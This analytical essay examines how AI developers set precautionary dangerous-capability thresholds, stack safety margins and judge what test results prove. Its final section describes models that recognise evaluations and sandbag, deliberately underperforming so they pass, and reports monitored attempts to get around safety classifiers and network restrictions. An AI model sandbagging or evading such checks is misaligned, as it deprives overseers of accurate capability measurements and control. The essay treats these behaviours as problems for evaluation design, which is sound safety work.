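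Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the results. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary, because it wanted to be ready and to learn how to run them. It also warned that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold. Its caution with Opus 4 was therefore partly a response to uncertainty and partly a matter of convenience, and "cannot rule out" covers both. Anthropic's stated reasons don't include a score multiplied by a series of factors.

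In the same round of tests, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, for Opus 4. It also found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, and released it under the older safeguards. A stack large enough to put every model over the threshold would have put Sonnet 4 over it as well. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic never explained how it reached the Sonnet 4 finding, and that being weaker than Opus 4 doesn't prove that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic drew the line between the two models in the right place.

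One OpenAI decision from the same period looks too lenient. In the spring of 2025 the company said its models were on the cusp of the High level in biology, and rated o3 below it. Yet o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. Stein-Perlman thinks those results suggest that o3 had the dangerous ability and certainly don't rule it out. Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, and called this a precaution. The change could reflect extra caution, or a late response to evidence OpenAI already had.

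By September 2026 the novice threshold no longer distinguished between Anthropic's best models. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is close to what CBRN-3 described, and it is a positive finding rather than a failure to rule the capability out. If the judgment is correct, Anthropic applied its precaution to Opus 4 at most about sixteen months early, if it was early at all.

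### A laboratory test of the 2025 precaution

A trial that began a month after Opus 4's release offers a partial check on whether the caution was excessive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included the Opus 4 series and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology answers. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

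The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

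After seeing how few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a considerable benefit, but an improvement of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. The analysis was unplanned, which makes it weaker evidence.

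The trial bears most directly on the step from proxy tests to real ability. Models had been beating experts on written biology tests, so an assessor who treated those scores as real ability would have expected AI to help novices a great deal. The researchers surveyed specialists and skilled forecasters, who predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual gain was much smaller. For mid-2025 models, then, treating benchmark success as practical help for a novice was probably a very conservative assumption.

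The trial cannot show that Anthropic or OpenAI was wrong to take precautions, because it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Anthropic also had to decide in May 2025, before anybody had the result, and had to consider people more determined and better organised than volunteers working four hours a day. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

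In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do the steps separately. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so more practice with prompting might not have helped much.

Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. This limits how well the trial's results apply to 2026, because better models may give fewer wrong answers, and the trial's estimate would then be too low for them.

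### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI moved quickly from precautionary cyber decisions to a firm finding. Under the company's definitions, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

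In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber at launch, and said the rating was a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cyber. If the August statement had come only from excess caution, further work would probably have weakened it, but OpenAI instead moved from not ruling out the rating to assigning it. This sequence supports measured ability as the cause but does not prove it, because OpenAI made both judgements itself.

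The dates also show that OpenAI did not have a margin as large as the tenfold one in the invented example. A lead time of 13 months would have triggered the Critical level in August 2025, half a year before the company treated any model as High. Cyber ability may not grow at the same rate as time horizons, but a margin that large would be hard to reconcile with the order of events at almost any recent pace of growth.

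### The thresholds that still separate models

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold when it can functionally replace the rare experts needed for work on novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty", and also found the newer Mythos 5.2 below it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports some of the test results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on its system card. Teams of experts used the model to write research proposals in scenarios involving rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No proposal to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly. These measurements still distinguish one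 model from the next, and they show a particular weakness that keeps the model below the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short but complains that Anthropic never states what result would have changed that finding.

Anthropic also says Mythos 5.2 has not yet reached its second cyber tier, which requires a model to conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously while developing new methods of attack. OpenAI had put Astra at its own top cyber level two months earlier. The two companies word their levels differently, so the contrast may reflect the definitions more than the models.

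The tests for these higher levels are becoming obsolete faster than the thresholds. Mythos 5.2 has essentially reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, though it solved only 341 of 869 problems on ExploitGym, which includes some problems with no solution. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, and that the company kept its "low" risk rating for automated research with noticeably less conviction. OpenAI has been adding harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes exploratory tests in which a model must predict the results of unpublished biology experiments or carry out simulated laboratory work on its own.

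Models can reach the top score on a test and still be below the threshold, but the test no longer shows how far they are from it. The assessor then has to rely on expert judgement or wider margins, and wider margins make it more likely that every frontier model will be judged to be over the threshold. Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes for both novel weapons and AI research, so findings from before and after August 2026 are not strictly comparable.

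### The AI research threshold, where almost any margin is enough

The AI research threshold shows what happens when a model is very close to the line. Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at either a model that could replace all of the company's researchers or a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" such a doubling.

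The estimates came close to 2 without passing it:

- In August 2026 Anthropic's public report said the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and still thought it plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.
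- In late September, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5.
- In early November METR published its own estimate after an eleven-week investigation. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, gives it as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- On 9 November, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic gave 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data, the figure was 2 or more.

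Anthropic concluded in the card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. That finding follows from comparing the central estimate with the threshold. Requiring 95% confidence would have changed the finding to "cannot rule out" without any stacking, since almost a third of the fits were over the threshold. Raising the estimate by 7%, far less than any single allowance in the invented example, would also have put it over. Mowshowitz argues on these grounds that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold.

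The next day Anthropic stated, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on what it observed in current models. The conclusion therefore depended on a forecast, though the remaining gap to the threshold was small. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Outsiders can't tell how cautious the forecast was.

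METR had already come close to the same view about earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. It describes the threshold as an early warning and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, had faulted the company for too little caution, finding that it had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

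Little of the evidence for the final decision is public. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help others speed up. He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

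## What an evaluation still tells us when most models are flagged

A 7% margin would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's AI research threshold. Published findings still fall on both sides of most thresholds, but a developer that stacked its margins freely could flag nearly every model it tested. Strict safeguards on all those models might be justified. The value of running the tests would depend on how much their results change what people believe and do.

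### How much a flag changes the estimate

The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence, because safe and dangerous models produce it equally often.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor gives a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing it, which is odds of 1 to 4. A stacked test flags 99.9% of dangerous models, but its margins also push 90% of safe models over the threshold. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1.11 and raises the probability of danger only to about 22%. A test with smaller margins flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the probability to about 44%.

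| | Stacked test | Sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all models flagged | 92% | 43% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Average information from one test | 0.03 bits | 0.22 bits |

A bit is the information gained by learning how a fair coin landed. Learning for certain whether this model is dangerous would provide only 0.72 bits, because the assessor already thinks it probably isn't. On average, the stacked test provides about 4% of that information and the sharper test provides about 31%.

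A pass on the stacked test is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a pass on the sharper test. Only one dangerous model in a thousand passes the stacked test, compared with one in twenty for the sharper test, so a pass lowers the probability of danger to a quarter of a percent. *Dangerous capability tests* suit weak models. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would pass almost any of them, and *Safety Cases* rates such an argument as potentially strong if the developer shows a large margin. It also predicts that the argument will fail as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. The stacked test therefore gives strong evidence mainly for models that few people were worried about.

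The LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the same lopsidedness in real tests. If a model fails, it is probably safe, but if it succeeds, nobody can be sure that it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves an ability and a failure proves little, which appears to be the opposite view. Both can be right, because a success on a proxy test proves only that the model can do the proxy, and a failure may reflect poor elicitation. Margins for weak elicitation and later fine-tuning allow for evaluators who didn't bring out a model's full ability, which is why it is so informative when a model is not flagged despite them.

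### Acting on a low probability

A 22% chance of danger can be ample reason for strict safeguards, because the two possible mistakes are unequal. Let C be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that is in fact safe, and L the loss that the safeguards avoid if the model is dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The two are equal at

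p = C ÷ (C + L)

and above that cut-off it is cheaper to act. If the loss avoided is 20 times the cost of acting, the cut-off is 4.8%. If it is 100 times the cost, the cut-off is just under 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives an equivalent rule for odds, in which a developer should deploy only if the odds of danger are no higher than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of releasing an unsafe model.

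This is the best defence of a developer that treats almost everything as dangerous, and it is a good one where the harm would be a pandemic and the downside of the safeguards is some blocked biology questions. But it justifies the safeguards even if nobody runs an evaluation, because the assessor in the example started at 20%, already far above both cut-offs. Anthropic did much the same when it decided on stronger safeguards for its next model before testing Claude Opus 4.

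The rule also assumes that p is an honest estimate. The cut-off already accounts for the harms being unequal, so an assessor who also inflates p accounts for this twice. Suppose the cut-off is 4.8% and the assessor triples every probability as a precaution. The developer then acts whenever the honest estimate is above 1.6%, as though necessary action prevented 62 times as much harm as unnecessary action causes, instead of 20 times. Someone may prefer the higher ratio, but the tripling introduced it without anyone openly choosing it.

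### When a test result is worth having

The value of information is how much a result is expected to improve a decision. Even a carefully run test has no value for a decision if every result would lead to the same action. The table shows the value of the two invented tests, counting the cost of needless safeguards on one safe model as 1. The saving is relative to the best the developer could do with no test.

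| Loss avoided | Cut-off | Best action with no test | Saving from stacked test | Saving from sharper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | No safeguards | 0 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Safeguards | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.0% | Safeguards | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Safeguards | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 20, the developer would put safeguards on every model without a test, at an expected cost of 0.8 per model. The stacked test lets it avoid unnecessary safeguards on only the 8% of models that are safe and pass. The sharper test raises that share to 56% and is worth almost five times as much, even though it misses more dangerous models.

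With a loss of 100, the stacked test is the better one. A pass on the sharper test leaves a 1.8% chance of danger, above the 1% cut-off, so the developer should install safeguards whatever the result, and the test can't change the decision. A pass on the stacked test leaves a 0.25% chance, which is low enough to release the model without safeguards. The stacked test overtakes the sharper one at a loss of about 49. Above a loss of 400, even a pass on the stacked test would not justify releasing the model without safeguards, and the developer would do better to spend its testing budget on the safeguards. The more informative test is therefore not always the better one. The sharper test yields nine times as many bits, but a developer guarding against a catastrophe may need the stronger evidence from a pass on the stacked test, even though such passes are rare.

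A result can also be worthless because nobody is able or obliged to use it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, argues that evaluation "has value only through a repair that depends on it". The firm received findings every fortnight for five months, but its engineers changed the live system only three times. It probably had enough information and made too few repairs, though it may instead have bundled many repairs into a few releases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of their own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

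An evaluation may still inform other decisions when it no longer affects whether a model is released. Barnett and Thiergart mention the scientific value of learning how abilities develop, early warning of which jobs AI may automate, and a shared reference point for governments debating regulation. For these purposes, the test results can be much more useful than a flag that every model receives.

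### How strong a pass can be

Two papers from 2026 work out how much evidence a test needs before anyone can claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treated the claim as a one-sided statistical test. The starting hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least as often as a safety threshold, p₀. The assessor observes k successes in n independent trials and has to show that a model at the threshold would rarely do so badly. For an exact test, that chance is

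P(k or fewer successes) = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of (n choose i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n − i)

and the usual standard is 5% or less. The model that broke into 3 of 20 practice networks shows how demanding this is. If the threshold is a 30% success rate, a model exactly at the threshold would manage 3 or fewer about 11% of the time, so the assessor cannot claim that this one is below it. The claim becomes possible at a threshold of about 35%, more than twice the observed rate of 15%. With no successes at all, the sum reduces to (1 − p₀)^n, and showing that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials.

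Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, in which the assessor updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. They also add corrections for testing several abilities at once, since ten tests give ten chances of a false reassurance. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten abilities each needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299. They applied the methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent abilities had too few trials to support their policy claims. The conclusions in those reports were not cautious enough, and better statistics would have changed some of the passes to "cannot rule out".

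Kaur asks how far a clean result should move an assessor's beliefs. If n independent trials produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n

where q₁ is the chance that one trial draws harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the same chance for an acceptable one. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. After 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set called AdvBench, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and lowers a 20% probability of danger to 1.8%, as a pass on the sharper test does. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 16%. Cutting the odds of danger tenfold takes 458 prompts at the 1% rate and 46,049 at a rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

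Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, and a single clean campaign is as informative as about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign finds harm equally often in both kinds of model, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and provides no evidence. A flag in a single trial has a likelihood ratio of q₁ ÷ q₀, so it also provides almost no evidence when stacked margins push q₀ up towards q₁.

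Replacing the invented 99.9% and 90% with real figures therefore requires measuring both rates. Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The other rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

Kaur assumes the harm rates and does not claim that any particular danger is too rare to test for. The formulas also treat prompts as independent, but test writers usually produce them in families of similar prompts. If each family has 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the test is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts. The finding that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure also needs care. At the 1% rate with 520 prompts, a dangerous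 model should fail about five times, so one failure is evidence that the model is the safer kind. When the question is whether a model can do something at all, one reproducible success matters far more. If such a finding would be a false alarm 5% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 20, while a clean result's is close to 1.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

If almost every model receives the same verdict, people who see only the verdict cannot compare models or tell which safeguards a model needs. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, reports a profile with an entry for each stage of a misuse attempt instead of one score. One entry pairs how often the model refuses harmful requests with how harmful its answers are when it complies. Without the refusal rate, a reader could not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does.

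Suppose one model answers 1 in 10 harmful requests and its answers score 0.8 for harmfulness, while another answers 8 in 10 and its answers score 0.1. The product is 0.08 for both. But an attacker who removes the refusals gets dangerous help from the first model and very little from the second. The first model's developer should worry about stolen weights and fine-tuning, while the second's should not spend much on preventing either.

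Separate verdicts for each kind of harm are also useful if they can differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets numerical limits on the estimated likelihood that a model's help would lead to a weapon being deployed or to mass casualties. The tested model stayed under limits including 55%, 26% and 17% but went over the 7% limit in the radiological domain, which directs the developer's attention there. Tripling every estimate would have put more areas over their limits and hidden the difference.

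Flagging most models also hides trends in their abilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level of ability and within a margin below it, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching that level. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) gives similar advice based on a mathematical model of testing over time, in which evaluators do best by dividing their effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current frontier. Developers need the trend to manage their own margins. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allows the company to test more often, or to adjust its alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. A company that recorded only "flagged" for each model could not tell from those records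 when to make these changes.

### Crying wolf

People may also stop believing the warnings. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about their own method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their example, a developer admits that its model could help a novice cause large-scale harm but argues that safeguards keep the risk low. Paid testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer measures how long each harmful request takes them. The developer then uses a numerical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that delay would stop.

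The safety case itself stacks conservative assumptions: that the testers are more competent than the average novice attacker, that experts estimate the cost of account bans and the model's other inputs cautiously, and that the safeguards may suddenly fail altogether. Clymer and colleagues accept conservative choices as one way to handle uncertain inputs, but warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. They call for reliable evaluations that do not depend on heavy conservatism. They offer no data on how companies or governments respond to repeated alarms, so the warning is a judgement.

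In the invented example, about 78% of the models flagged by the stacked test are safe, compared with 56% for the sharper test. Suppose the loss avoided is 20 times the cost of safeguards, and a developer using the stacked test begins to doubt its flags and ignores some at random. If it ignores even one flag in forty, it does slightly worse than a developer that runs no tests and puts safeguards on every model. Ignoring flags would do less harm if the developer could pick out the safe models, but the flag doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

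A false alarm is also hard to recognise afterwards, unlike an office fire alarm, where everyone can see that there was no fire. If a developer installs strict safeguards on a flagged model and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless, so sceptics and supporters can both cite the outcome as evidence.

### Publishing the score with the verdict

Much of the information lost in the verdicts is still in the raw results, because a margin changes a model's verdict but not its score. If the two invented tests are the same test with different margins, each flags models above its own cut-off on one scale. A reader who sees a model's score can then tell whether it falls below both cut-offs, between them, or above both.

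| Score | Verdict with stacked margins | Chance that the model is dangerous | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pass | 0.25% | 8% |
| Middle | Flag | 2.0% | 49% |
| High | Flag | 44.2% | 43% |

The stacked verdict gives the last two groups the same label and implies a 22% chance of danger for both, though no model in the table is near 22%. If the developer publishes the score, a regulator can see whether a flagged model is at 2% or 44%, and a low score can still reassure a company guarding against a catastrophe. The developer can do this without relaxing any safeguard, but it must also publish how the evaluators elicited the score, how many attempts they allowed and what margins they then applied.

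Clymer and colleagues go further and have the developer update a risk estimate continuously while the model is in use. In one simulation, every safeguard failed at once, and the estimated risk took three months to rise above the limit. The developer allows itself one month to respond, so a rising estimate would give it time to repair the safeguards or restrict access, whereas a permanent flag would not reveal the failure.

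A published score is useless once models reach the top of the scale, as they have on ExploitBench. It also doesn't help an official whose rule refers only to the verdict.

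## How a cautious assumption can make an AI assessment less safe

So far, stacked margins in AI have led to needless safeguards and lost information. Nuclear analysts found a more serious problem when a pessimistic input made a simulated accident look milder than a realistic input did. AI assessments could go wrong in a similar way through at least five mechanisms. Developers' documents show parts of some of these mechanisms, and the rest are inferences that nobody has checked against a real decision.

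### An inflated baseline

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline, such as a world without AI or a rival's existing model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this approach generally sensible and note that a difference in risk is easier to measure than total risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case for models with public weights. If such a model only repeats abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere, it adds little risk.

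Overestimating the risk from existing models can make a new model look safer, because the assessor subtracts that baseline to find the risk the new model adds. Suppose an existing model gives a certain attacker a 10% chance of success, but its developer cautiously estimates 30%. A new model gives the same attacker a 25% chance. The real increase is 15 percentage points, but an assessor who subtracts the cautious figure from the realistic one finds no increase. If the assessor triples both figures, the increase is overstated at 45 points. Caution therefore understates the increase only when it raises the baseline estimate by more than it raises the new model's.

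In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way. They warn that a company may overestimate a rival's model and use the estimate to justify weakening its own safeguards. They cite Claude Opus 4 as an example of how hard it is for a company to assess even its own model. A rival that mistook Anthropic's precaution for a finding about the model's capabilities would have set its baseline too high.

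This evidence consists of provisions in company policies, and Williams and colleagues do not describe a company that weakened its safeguards because of an inflated baseline. OpenAI's provision also has strict conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other model lacks comparable safeguards, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The best objection is that a cautious assumption can also lead to more protection, as it did when Anthropic used its own earlier models as a baseline. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether the model has the CB-1 ability to help novices with known weapons. But Opus 5 is more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as having that ability, so the company gave Opus 5 the same kind of protections.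 An inflated rating does little harm if the safeguards match it, but it becomes dangerous when the rating rises without stronger safeguards, or when another company uses the rating without adopting the safeguards.

Comparing a model's risk with a baseline can mislead even when the baseline is accurate, because many small increases can add up. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions, as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models, which a developer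 cannot withdraw.

Overestimating the existing risk speeds up this drift. If five developers in turn each accept a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, the risk grows to 1.61 times its starting level. If each of them also overestimates the existing risk by 20% but measures its own model accurately, the risk grows to about four times that level.

A fixed baseline stops the drift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) both start from an estimate of the risk without significant use of AI. The second paper relies heavily on historical event rates for this estimate, and notes that the approach works differently for loss of control over an AI system, where no such baseline exists. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial check because they assess the total risk from all its models together.

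### The strongest attacker

Assuming a highly skilled attacker is the cautious choice when the question is whether anyone could cause a given harm with the model. It can be the optimistic choice when the question is how much the model adds, because experts need less help. These figures are invented:

| | State intelligence service | Criminals with little skill |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 10 | 10,000 |
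| Success rate without the model | 40% | 1% |
| Success rate with the model | 44% | 2% |
| Extra successful attacks | 0.4 | 100 |
| Loss per successful attack | $100 million | $1 million |
| Extra loss per year | $40 million | $100 million |

An assessor who studied only the state service would find that the model raises its success rate by a tenth, and would miss the larger loss. Focusing on the state service could also misdirect the safeguards. A state service might steal the model's weights, so a developer worried about theft would spend heavily on security. But the criminals would probably use the public product, where monitoring and account bans matter more.

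Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on a few abilities, such as help with weapons or AI research, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to a model and what they connect it to. In their example of a cyber risk, a moderately resourced group uses AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages to small businesses. AI saves the group time and expertise at each step, so attacks become more frequent and more successful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models a range of attackers rather than one, from low-skill phishing to espionage by the most capable groups.

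Assuming a strong attacker may have drawn effort away from likelier harms, but this is an inference. Nobody appears to have compared a developer's testing budget with the harms its models cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes the narrow focus on severe and irreversible risks as deliberate and says many developers also have broader policies. The Opus 5 system card supports this, since it also covers child safety, self-harm, election integrity and influence campaigns.

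There is also a strong argument for looking at the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that good average results can hide rare but severe failures. It argues that alignment research must bound the worst outcomes because extreme losses are more likely than a bell curve implies (a "fat tail") and because some of the danger comes from adversaries. In the table, raising the loss from a successful state attack to $500 million would make that scenario twice as costly as the criminal one. The assessment should therefore include the strongest attacker, but it should not assume that covering this attacker covers all the weaker ones.

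### Threats nobody tested

A safety margin on a test score covers only the threat being tested. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer describes many of its assumptions as conservative, but all of them concern one route to harm. The developer separately claims that the assistant could push the risk over the threshold only by this route, and that claim depends on experts' reading of the capability tests. If the experts have missed a route, a larger margin on the known one won't protect against it.

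Nuclear analysts can miss a phenomenon too, but they start from a plant with known parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail, and that this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. They describe a newer method of searching systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. This should find more routes to harm, though it can't show that none remain. Barnett and Thiergart think a claim to have covered every threat may be defensible for human misuse, if evaluators can find everything that attackers would. They consider covering every threat infeasible for future AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that people overlook.

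### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly make this distinction and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release harder. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

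An assessor who multiplies a model's score by some factor to allow for poor elicitation is assuming that the score is related to the model's true ability. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, can break this relation. If a model deliberately scores zero, its score is still zero after a tenfold margin. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if a model can sandbag, every statement about its ability carries "an unmeasurable error". In the case it discusses, the developer responds by using controls that don't depend on measured ability. Detection works on the code that the AI agent produces, and the physical safeguards are the same however capable the agent is.

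Sandbagging can also make a larger margin a disadvantage. In the example of the two invented tests, 20% of models are dangerous before testing. Suppose that 5% of the dangerous models detect the test and score low enough to pass at any margin, and that no safe model does this.

| Test | Share of safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous, without sandbagging | Same chance, with sandbagging |
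|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper test | 70% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Stacked test | 10% | 0.25% | 11% |
| Stacked test with still larger margins | 5% | Almost 0% | 20% |

Without sandbagging, a pass on the stacked test is the best evidence of safety. When some models sandbag, the larger margins remove honest safe models from the passing group but leave the sandbaggers in, so a pass on the stacked test is weaker evidence than a pass on the sharper one. In the last row, a pass provides no evidence because the chance of danger after it is 20%, the same as before the test. A company that reserves light safeguards for models with very large margins could end up giving them mostly to sandbaggers.

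The 5% is invented, and the result depends on it. If a sandbagging model holds back only a little, the shortfall is an ordinary elicitation gap, and a margin can cover it. There is also some evidence against frequent sandbagging. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging, although it did find attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But monitoring would probably miss deliberate failures that looked like honest ones.

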